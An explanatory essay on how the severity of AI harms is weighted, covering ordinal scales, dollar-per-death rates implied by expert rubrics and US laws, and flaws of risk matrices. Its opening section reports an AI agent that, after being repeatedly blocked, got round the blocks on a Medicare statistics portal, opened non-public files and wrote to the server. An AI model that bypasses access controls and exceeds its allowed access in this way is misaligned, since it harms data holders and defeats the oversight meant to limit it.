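# How the severity of AI harms is weighted, and whether the weights can be defended

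## What is a severity weight, and which decisions turn on it?

A severity weight is a number for how much one kind or amount of harm counts relative to another. People who rank the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) need such numbers, or a substitute, because the harms differ in kind. A hiring program might turn away a qualified applicant, a diagnostic tool might miss a tumour, and a chatbot might leak a medical record. A regulator with one team of inspectors has to decide which of these to investigate first. Counting cases isn't enough, because a thousand leaked records may or may not be worse than one missed tumour.

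An incident in Australia shows how much a count of damage and a judgement of severity can differ. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a portal holding statistics, such as spending figures, for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), researchers at the US company OpenAI had set an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent found a way round the blocks, opened files that were not public and wrote files to the server. When a journalist asked how many of 27 million Australians the breach had affected, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese answered that there was no evidence it had affected any. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email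 to the government, which reported no sign that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. The information the agent took has since become public anyway, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

On that count the damage is close to nil. Yet Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and in November called the incident "completely unacceptable", while granting that its direct implications were minor. The same day the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties.

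Albanese's statements were consistent, because his complaint covered three separate concerns. The first was delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but wrote to the government only on 10 September, to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The second was that the agent disregarded the blocks. The third was about the future, and other areas where the implications might be more serious. This worry has some basis, because the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another government body before it turned to the Medicare portal. But it concerns what a similar agent might do next time, not how bad this breach was. Anyone who rates the incident has to decide first which of these concerns belong in the rating.

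### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and risk combines severity with likelihood. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has nearly the same definition, combining the probability of harm with its severity. Neither definition specifies how to measure severity or how to combine it with probability.

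Raters often let luck affect their severity ratings. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, the report classes this as a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", a fault that could plausibly cause harm later. The fault and the severity of the injury it threatens are the same in all three cases, so a rater who marks the empty junction "minor" because nobody got hurt has confused how bad the harm would be with whether it happened. In these terms, the Medicare breach was probably both a harm event of low severity and a harm issue that could lead to something worse.

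### Levels, anchors and weights

Few raters write down a weight. They usually pick a severity level from a scale, such as 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The description or number that defines a level is its anchor. For example, "more than 1 million deaths" could anchor the top level. Without anchors, two people can both choose "severe" and mean quite different things.

The choice of anchors also determines which harms a rater looks for. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) offers a scale for the magnitude of AI impacts that closely follows one NIST had written for information security. Its main change was to add factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society, which was a judgment about which harms matter.

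Level numbers carry less information than weights, though they look similar. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sets out the standard classification of scales, and two of its four types matter here. An ordinal scale gives an order but not the size of the gaps. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful, so a 50-kilogram sack is half as heavy as a 100-kilogram one. Severity levels are ordinal, but severity weights need a ratio scale because they are meant to support statements such as "one of these counts as much as ten of those".

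A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose one AI system causes two harms at level 3, while another causes one harm at level 4 and one at level 1. Adding the levels gives 6 against 5, so the first system looks worse. Now renumber the five steps as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Their order is unchanged, but the totals become 8 and 9, and the second system looks worse. Nothing about the harms has changed, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one numbering to the other. (Multiplying severity levels by likelihood levels runs into the same trouble.)

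### Facts about damage and judgements of how much it matters

Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch case that reporters exposed in 2018. The country's tax authority had used a predictive model to identify likely welfare fraud, and the model wrongly flagged thousands of families. The authority stopped their childcare benefits, and many fell into debt. The model treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so the false accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families.

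Much of what we would want to know about this case is factual, such as how many households lost benefits, how large the debts were, and how long they lasted. We can answer such questions from records and interviews, at least in principle. But neither these facts nor an audit of the model would settle whether a debt that follows from a discriminatory accusation is worse than the same debt after a clerical mistake, how much worse it is, or how either debt compares with a broken leg. These are questions about value, and a severity weight is a numerical answer to them.

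Scores on a rating form don't show whether reviewers disagree about facts or about values. Suppose two reviewers score the Dutch case 2 and 4. If the first expects families to repay their debts within a month and the second expects evictions, better data may bring their scores closer. If both expect the same evictions, more data will not help much. They will have to argue about what matters, or find a fair way to choose a number while they still disagree.

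The two questions overlap somewhat, because calling something a harm already involves a value judgement. When CSET's annotators reviewed about 100 AI incidents, they disagreed more often about intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly, than about tangible ones such as injury or financial loss. They identified death most consistently. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera, installed to follow the ball, repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for it during a match in October 2020 and missed the play. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would see this as an inconvenience, and others as emotional distress and therefore harm. Part of that disagreement is factual, since one could ask the referee, but the answer would not settle whether embarrassment of that sort belongs on a list of AI harms.

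### Why the same error weighs differently in different places

The football camera and the Dutch model both made classification errors. The camera's error made viewers miss part of a match, while the Dutch model mistook honest families for fraudsters and left households insolvent. A self-driving Uber car made the same type of error in Arizona in 2018, when its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised one too late, and the car killed that person. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to severity unless one also knows where the system runs and what people do with its output.

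The same loss can have a different weight in different settings. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a depot that uses AI to decide which vehicles to repair first. A delay there often just costs money, and an analyst could reasonably record it as a financial loss. But if the vehicles have to be ready for a mission, the same delay has consequences beyond the money lost. The weight of a leaked file presumably depends on the setting too.

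This is awkward for companies that build general-purpose systems. NIST observes that the developer of an AI system often has no information about how others may use it, while those who deploy it may not realise that their use brings risks the developer never considered. NIST's framework helps organisations prioritise risks but does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate, which NIST considers "highly contextual".

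That is a sensible position for a document meant to serve every industry, but it means two companies can follow the same guidance and rank the same pair of harms in opposite orders. An outsider cannot tell whether they disagree about facts or values unless both publish their weights. NIST also advises that development and deployment should stop where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. It does not define "severe" or "catastrophic", so whoever applies the advice has to define them.

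### Where weights steer decisions

Organisations most often encounter severity weights in a risk matrix, a grid of severity levels against likelihood levels whose cells give each risk a score or colour that sets its priority. Legislators build the weights into risk tiers, categories that determine which duties apply to a use of AI. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. *Risk levels*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states the principle that higher risk brings stricter regulation. Funders and laboratories rely on severity weights to set research priorities, since a decision to study one harm before another usually depends on some view of which is worse.

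The table below uses invented figures for three harms that AI systems cause in a year. Each total is the number of cases multiplied by the severity weight of one case.

| Harm | Cases | Total if every case counts 1 | Total if a missed diagnosis counts 40 | Total if a missed diagnosis counts 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked medical record | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful job rejection | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
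| Missed diagnosis | 4 | 4 | 160 | 240 |

In the last two columns, a wrongful rejection counts 1 and a leaked record counts 0.1, and only the weight of a missed diagnosis differs. Wrongful rejections rank first when that weight is 40, and missed diagnoses rank first when it is 60. The two tie at 50, where four missed diagnoses count as much as 200 wrongful rejections. The number of people harmed is the same throughout, so a funder who followed the table would move money from one problem to the other purely because of a judgement about how bad a missed diagnosis is.

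### Lists without stated weights

An analyst who counts cases without assigning weights gets the column in which every case counts 1. In that column, leaked records rank far ahead and missed diagnoses come last. The plain count is still a weighting, because it treats a leaked record as being as bad as a missed diagnosis. Few people would defend the resulting order if asked directly whether the two are equally bad.

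In June 2023 the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports, held more than 540 distinct incidents. The scheme that Hoffmann and Frase describe for classifying them treats any injury as a tangible harm, even scraped skin, and leaves severity and spread to future work. A tally of such incidents counts a scraped knee the same as a fatal crash, so if it doubles in a year, the cause might be more deaths or more grazes. Hoffmann and Frase do not offer their scheme as a ranking, and they say that research into measures of severity is under way. But a reader who uses the counts to decide what is getting worse is giving every incident equal weight.

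Leaving a harm out gives it a weight of zero. The same scheme records three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. It leaves privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions. Hoffmann and Frase say they chose harms that appear often in the database, that interest policymakers and researchers, and that annotators can assess with some certainty. Those are good reasons for a project that needs consistent data, but severity is not among them. Someone who ranked harms from the resulting data would give a leaked medical record no weight unless it also led to a harm that the scheme records.

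A list of harms assigns no weights until someone counts the entries or divides a budget evenly among them, which gives every entry the same weight. Equal weights can be reasonable, for instance where the harms are much alike or where nobody has grounds for preferring another ratio. But whoever chooses them should give a reason, as with any other weighting, and must also decide what counts as one entry. If four of the ten research topics on a list concern privacy, a funder who splits the money evenly gives privacy 40 per cent. If an editor first merges those four topics into one, the list has seven entries and privacy gets about 14 per cent.

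## What trade-offs do present AI severity scales contain?

Severity scales don't weight all harms equally, as a plain count does, but their weights are implicit, and a reader has to work them out from the anchors. If a scale puts 50 deaths and a $50 million loss at the same level, anyone who compares harms by level alone treats the two as equally bad, which implies that one death is as bad as a $1 million loss. The same calculation works for any two harms that share a level if both anchors contain numbers.

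### From CSET's categories to a numbered scale

One such scale, since adapted by several groups, began as the "overall severity" field in the first taxonomy that CSET applied to AI incidents, in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page reproduces the definitions. An incident counted as "severe" if it killed or gravely injured a small number of people, if it significantly disrupted finances, property, politics or civil liberties across at least a region, or if it nearly did either. A few deaths therefore ranked equal to a regional disruption of civil liberties, but the definitions gave no figures from which to calculate an exchange rate. The annotators do not seem to have applied the definitions strictly. They marked eight of 100 incidents as fatal, but rated only six "severe" and at most one "critical", the two levels meant for deaths. At least one fatal incident must have been rated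 lower, or "unclear".

The 2023 framework by Hoffmann and Frase categorized harms but left severity for later. Simon Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) added a severity scale, with ten harm types based on CSET's and quantifiable criteria for rating them. Mylius built the scale into a tool that rates incidents automatically, and the results appear on the AI Incident Tracker, a public website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker classifies 1,600 incidents. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page now lists 13 harm types, because the project has added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

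In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, adapted the CSET and Mylius material for a survey of 272 experts. They asked the experts how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be over five years, and gave them a rubric with ten columns, four of which appear here in shortened wording.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
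|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1M | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1M to $100M | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
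| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100M to $10B | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100B to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

### The price of a death at each level

A single level allows many exchange rates between deaths and money. Level 3 places one death alongside a $90 million loss, and 90 deaths alongside a $2 million loss. The thresholds between levels are more informative because the designers chose them to mark where each kind of harm becomes bad enough to move up a level.

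The rubric's thresholds imply a dollar value per death, and that value varies. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths in one column and $1 million to $100 million in the other, or about $1 million per death at both ends. (The rubric's term is "casualties", which presumably means deaths, because severe injuries without loss of life belong to level 2.) Level 4 starts at the same rate but ends at 1 million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Level 5 starts just above 1 million deaths and at $100 billion, or about $100,000 per death.

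At the top of level 4, a death is equated with a hundredth as much money as at the bottom, because the level covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a hundredfold range of money. The designers probably picked figures in each column that suited the word "severe" without working out the amount of money per death, since it seems unlikely that anyone meant to value lives less in large disasters.

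When US government agencies weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent, they use a "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's value for 2023 was $13.2 million, the total that 100,000 people would pay to prevent one expected death if each would pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. This is about 13 times the rate in level 3, 132 times the rate at the floor of level 5, and 1,320 times the rate at the top of level 4. By the department's figure, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths rather than 1 million.

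The official figure is an imperfect guide here because it comes from small risks in a rich country, and nobody designed it for a million deaths at once. Many people would consider a catastrophe on that scale worse than the same number of separate deaths, which makes the rubric's rates look even lower. A defender of the rubric could plausibly reply that a very large financial loss also causes deaths, through lost work and poorer health care. But $100 billion is only about a third of one per cent of annual US output, and a loss of that size would have to be extraordinarily deadly to match a million deaths.

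The other columns contain trade-offs too. The rubric rates a single fatal missed diagnosis (level 3) as worse than a leak of 1,000 people's medical records (at most level 2), but it rates a breach affecting just over 1 million people (level 4) as worse than 99 deaths (level 3). Election interference shares level 2 with injuries that kill nobody and with losses of no more than $1 million, which many voters would find odd. Saeri and colleagues give the number of deaths equivalent to systematic voter suppression as an example of a difficult comparison, but their table already implies an answer of between 1 and 99.

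### Whether the columns share a scale

Mylius would reject these sums as a reading of the original scale. The article introducing it declines to "assert equivalence between harm levels across categories" and offers only a relative measure within each one. On that view, each category in the table has its own scale, and a higher score for privacy (4) than for physical harm (3) does not show that the privacy harm is worse.

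The disclaimer holds only as long as nobody compares across columns, and the expert study required experts to do so. Instructions published by the research group MIT FutureTech told them to use the highest severity level where a risk could cause several types of harm. Each expert spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely each was, and the researchers then averaged the answers and compared the 24 risks. A risk that reaches level 5 through financial loss therefore counts the same as one that reaches it through deaths. Something similar happens on the tracker's website, where a ready-made filter in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident view* lists incidents "most severe first", apparently by their highest score in any column.

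Taking the highest level has an advantage over adding levels up. The maximum depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cannot change which of two systems is rated worse. Averaging afterwards loses this advantage, because an average depends on the gaps between levels. But taking the highest level requires levels to be ordered across columns as well as within them, and Mylius declined to claim an order across columns.

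The rule also means that the column with the lowest threshold determines the level. A risk that kills 900,000 people is level 4, while one that destroys $100 billion without killing anyone is level 5, although at the Department of Transportation's rate the first is about 120 times as bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have focused on one type of harm at the expense of others, for instance because financial harm was easy to quantify. If so, the low dollar value that the top of the scale implies for a life probably affected their answers.

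Causing several kinds of harm does not raise a system's level. A system that kills 50 people, costs $50 million and exposes the data of 500,000 is level 3, and so is a system that kills one person and does no other damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, where they made level 4 one of the conditions for referring an AI incident to international authorities. Of the ten cases they tested, two scored 3 in several columns and 4 in none, even though regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. One was about non-consensual deepfake images and the other about psychological harm from chatbots.

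Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that authoritarian lock-in, which shares level 5 with 1 million deaths, might belong nearer to 100 million. They also think that agreeing on better anchors would take a dedicated expert study. They needed a common scale to compare 24 risks, so adapting the best one they could find was reasonable. But their ranking therefore depends partly on exchange rates that the scale's first author had disowned.

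### Why the financial floor for "catastrophic" rose

The draft rubric set the financial floor of level 5 at $10 billion. Six experts who thought aloud as they worked through the questions before the main survey objected that this was too low relative to the other levels. Saeri and colleagues give two further reasons for raising it to $100 billion. Some AI-related risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year, based on an estimate they cite of the cost of cybercrime, and existing work on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more.

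The argument about present damage concerns the scale's usefulness more than the value of money. If today's losses already exceed the floor for "catastrophic", an expert who expects no change has to choose that level, and the scale cannot distinguish that forecast from a much worse one. This is a good reason to raise the financial threshold. But the death threshold stayed the same, so the change also raised the implied price of a death at the floor of level 5 from $10,000 to $100,000. Adjusting one column for practical reasons changes how its harms trade off against those in the other nine.

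The change also left a gap. Level 4 still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. The column for property damage has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues considered adding a level but judged that the extra effort for raters would outweigh the gain in precision. Extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap without a sixth level, but "severe" would then have covered a thousandfold range of losses.

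At least one expert, commenting on discrimination by AI systems, gave a figure that falls in the gap, doubting that practical measures could keep the cost much below $20 billion a year. The scale has no level for a loss of $20 billion, but summed over the survey's five years the loss is $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. Another expert pointed out that poor performance for some groups could cost companies well over $100 million across the world economy while other companies gained, and asked whether the losses and gains should cancel out. The rubric does not specify whether to sum losses over the five years or to subtract gains, so two people with the same facts and the same values could still choose different levels. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across the 10 per cent probability line they use in describing their results.

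### Language models as raters

Even well-chosen anchors help little if raters apply them differently. On the tracker, the rater is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Mylius's tool sent each incident to Claude Sonnet, a model made by the US company Anthropic, which first summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the risk. The model then rated the severity of each harm using only this structured list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so that a person could trace mistakes.

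Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents, and by much more for some. On anchors like those in the table, a two-point error can put a $50,000 loss in the same class as a $500 million one. The model and the humans differed more often, though, in the columns without numbers, where a rating depends on the wording of the reports.

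The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first attempt at validation. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and independently rated each incident for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It counts a gap of two levels four times as heavily as a gap of one. Before the discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.31, which is usually labelled only "fair".

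Several of the eight language models in the trial matched or beat that figure of 0.31 when the researchers compared the models' ratings with the agreed answers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to process thousands of reports, but 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison also favoured the models somewhat, because 0.31 measures how well one person agreed with another, whereas the models were compared with a consensus, from which discussion had presumably removed some individual mistakes. Each reviewer would probably have scored above 0.31 against that consensus too.

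Results also vary by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly beat the human figure for severity, but its consistency across repeated runs averaged only 69 per cent over the trial's five classification tasks, compared with 94 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers plan a larger study, with more incidents and a set held back for checking later versions.

The low agreement between the two human raters may be the more important result. They rated events that had already happened, using the same reports and the same anchors. Experts who apply a similar rubric to the next five years have less evidence, so some of the spread in their answers probably comes from differences in how they read the scale.

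### Deaths or dollars in laws and company policy

Legislators also pair deaths with dollars, usually to decide when a duty applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, does this when it defines "catastrophic risk". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from their internal use of the models. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives about $20 million per person. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly pairs the same $1 billion with more than 100 people, or about $10 million each.

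New York made the same change. As first signed, the RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harms" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that align the Act with California's law and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, lowers the threshold to more than 50 people and keeps the damage figure at $1 billion. The implied rate doubled in both states because the required number of people fell by half.

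OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, has a higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures are too vague to give a precise rate of dollars per person killed or gravely injured. Using 2,000 people and $200 billion gives $100 million per person, but other readings that fit the wording range from about $22 million (9,000 people and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 people and $900 billion).

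| Where the pair appears | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert study, floor of level 3 | 1 | $1M | $1 million |
| Expert study, top of level 4 | 1 million | $10B | $10,000 |
| Expert study, floor of level 5 | 1 million | $100B | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 | $1B | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 | $1B | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |

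Under the expert study's rubric, the deaths and dollar losses paired in the last two rows are not equally severe. Fifty deaths are level 3, while a loss of $1 billion is level 4. Thousands of deaths are level 4, while a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars is level 5. The threshold for "catastrophic" varies even more. It is just over 50 casualties in California and 1 million deaths in the rubric, and Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier forecasting study that put it at 800 million.

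An "or" in a threshold, however, means that either harm is enough to trigger the duty, not that the two are equally bad, so the $20 million figure is not California's valuation of a life. The same clause of SB 53 treats 51 serious injuries like 51 deaths, but this does not imply that Californian legislators consider an injury as bad as a death. They may have thought both outcomes bad enough to justify the duty. In a more extreme example, Gomez and colleagues list 100,000 affected clients and a financial impact of €100,000 among the thresholds for reporting a computer failure under European rules for banks and other financial firms. Dividing one by the other values each client's trouble at one euro, which the rule is plainly not meant to do.

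The sum matters more for the expert study, which uses its levels to rank risks. A legal threshold only determines whether a duty applies, so a regulator can still treat 51 deaths as far worse than a billion dollars of damage after receiving the reports. When researchers rank risks by level, two harms at the same level get the same score, and no later step in the calculation separates them.

Thresholds still involve a judgement about which harms matter, mainly in the harms they exclude. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither of SB 53's thresholds. They also object to SB 53's phrase "single incident". The European financial rules require firms to add together related failures that share a root cause, but SB 53 does not. Sixty deaths in separate incidents would therefore not meet the California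 threshold that 60 deaths in one incident would, even if the same fault in the same model caused them all.

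## What goes wrong when severity is multiplied by likelihood?

Many organisations prioritise harms with a risk matrix that combines severity and likelihood, often by multiplying their level numbers. Both numbers are ordinal, so the product can put harms in the wrong order.

### How to build and read a five-by-five matrix

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, summarises a 2013 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on how oil and gas companies use risk matrices. The designers first choose the number of levels and colours, most often five levels on each axis. They then list what could go wrong, estimate the severity and probability of each possible outcome, place each outcome in a cell, and rank the outcomes by score. Green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce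 if possible, and red means that someone has to act.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) gives a typical grid in its *General aviation policy framework appendix B*. Each score is the severity level, labelled "impact", multiplied by the likelihood level.

| Likelihood | Very low impact (1) | Low (2) | Medium (3) | High (4) | Very high (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
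| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A hospital that rates a missed tumour as "possible" for likelihood and "high" for severity would read a score of 12 off the matrix. The matrix's designers decide what those words mean. According to *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), they can define the bands on each axis in words alone ("remote", "severe"), by an example such as a single death, or by a numerical range such as 1 to 10 deaths. The cells can also hold a label, a score or a priority category, so a matrix does not have to involve multiplication.

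Drawing the line between green and red takes more than technical knowledge. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that deciding whether a general-purpose AI model's risks are acceptable is partly a moral judgement. They argue that under the EU's AI Act neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make that part of the decision alone, because it depends on what society finds acceptable.

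### When 12 is less than 10

Suppose harm A has severity 5 and likelihood 2, and harm B has severity 3 and likelihood 4. On the CAA's grid, A scores 10 and B scores 12, so B ranks higher. This ranking would be right if severity 5 were five-thirds as bad as severity 3 and likelihood 4 were twice as probable as likelihood 2, but few scales work that way.

If each step on both scales means a factor of ten, A is 100 times as severe as B and B is 100 times as likely as A, so the two risks are equal. If each severity step means a factor of 100 while each likelihood step still means a factor of ten, A is 10,000 times as severe and B is still only 100 times as likely, so A's risk is 100 times B's. In general, A's risk is B's multiplied by (severity factor ÷ likelihood factor)². The scores stay at 10 and 12 in every case. Often a scale has no single factor, as in the rubric Saeri and colleagues gave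 their experts, where the steps are uneven within a column and differ between columns.

If each step on the scales is tenfold, the levels should be added, because they count powers of ten and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. A and B both add up to 7, which correctly shows a tie. Multiplying the levels instead favours harms in the middle of both scales over harms that are extreme on one, which gives people who worry about unlikely AI catastrophes a reason to object. A "rare" harm with "very high" impact scores 5 on the grid, below an "unlikely" harm with "medium" impact at 6, although with tenfold steps the first risk is ten times as large.

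The direction of the numbering can also change the ranking. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that 5 of the 30 petroleum papers they reviewed used scales on which 1 was the worst level. On such scales, A scores 1 × 4 = 4 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6. Lower scores are now more serious, so A ranks above B. Two companies could therefore agree about both harms and still rank them in opposite orders because they number their levels in different directions.

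### Errors that better numbers do not remove

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that serious errors would remain even if the levels were proportional to real quantities, because each cell covers a range of risks and the ranges overlap.

Suppose a risk matrix divides likelihood and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, into five equal bands numbered 1 to 5, and multiplies the band numbers to get a score. A harm with likelihood 0.41 and severity 0.41 scores 9, while one with likelihood 0.39 and severity 0.79 scores 8. Multiplying the original values gives a risk of about 0.17 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so the lower score belongs to a risk nearly twice as large. Cox calls the related problem of very different risks receiving identical ratings "range compression". He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for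 example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Risk matrices give the worst results when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. Cox showed that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than picking at random. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide each axis at 0.5 and rate a harm "low" if it is in the lower half on both axes and "medium" if it is in the upper half on only one. If every harm's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every medium harm is a smaller risk than every low one. A harm with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a risk of 0.14, while one with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, with a risk of 0.09. In a list of AI harms that runs from frequent chatbot errors to rare disasters, the more severe harms probably also tend to be rarer.

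Cox also objected that nobody can assign a severity category objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A security flaw in a chatbot might expose no one's data or a million people's. One rater may score the typical case and another the worst case, and both would be following the instructions. With an ordinary matrix, raters must choose a single cell, whereas the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey could spread their answers over several levels.

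### What a consistent matrix must look like

Cox then asked what could be salvaged. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on the paper, sets out three conditions that a coloured matrix should meet if risk is probability times impact:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
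- **Betweenness:** a line that rises in both probability and impact from a green cell to a red one passes through some other colour on the way, so that a tiny change cannot turn green into red.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green.

The third condition has to be limited to the extremes because no grid can meet it fully. Points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher impact must be paired with a lower probability to give the same product. The edges of cells are horizontal and vertical, so these curves cut across cells.

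Because of the same slope, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one in a consistent matrix. The equal-risk curve through the middle of the shared edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Cox proved from the three conditions that the bottom row and left column must be entirely green, and that the second row from the bottom and second column from the left can't contain any red. With three colours, this leaves one possible scheme for a three-by-three matrix, with a single red cell in the top right corner. It also leaves only one for a four-by-four matrix, with four red cells in that corner.

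On the CAA's grid, the theorem would make "rare, very high" green and would prevent harm A, which is "unlikely, very high", from being red. This is because the lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so it includes disasters so improbable that their risk is negligible, as well as much more worrying ones. The result sounds reckless if "very high" includes a disaster that kills millions. A designer who wants some rare catastrophes to be red could start the lowest band above zero, or add a separate rule for catastrophes and give up the idea that risk is simply probability times impact.

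Designers often ignore these constraints. Most of the petroleum papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined contained risk matrices with inconsistent colours, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### Bands, boundaries and money

Scoring losses in bands can also misdirect spending on safety. JPT gives an example in which losses of $5 million to $20 million are "severe" and score 5, and anything above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6. A loss of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout, scores the same as one just over $20 million. Suppose a company can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would cut a possible loss from $50 billion to $21 million, and the second would cut a different one from $21 million to $19 million. Only the second would lower a score, from 6 to 5. Cox concluded more generally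 that the categories in a risk matrix cannot guide an effective allocation of resources.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also tested whether the choice of boundaries between bands affects a ranking. They kept the first band on each axis fixed, used a multiplier to set the width of the others, and then varied the multiplier. The ranking depended on the multiplier, except for consequences scored in ascending order, and small changes in the boundaries could produce large changes in the ranking. They found no accepted method for choosing the boundaries, and noted that many practitioners use the ones in their company's manual.

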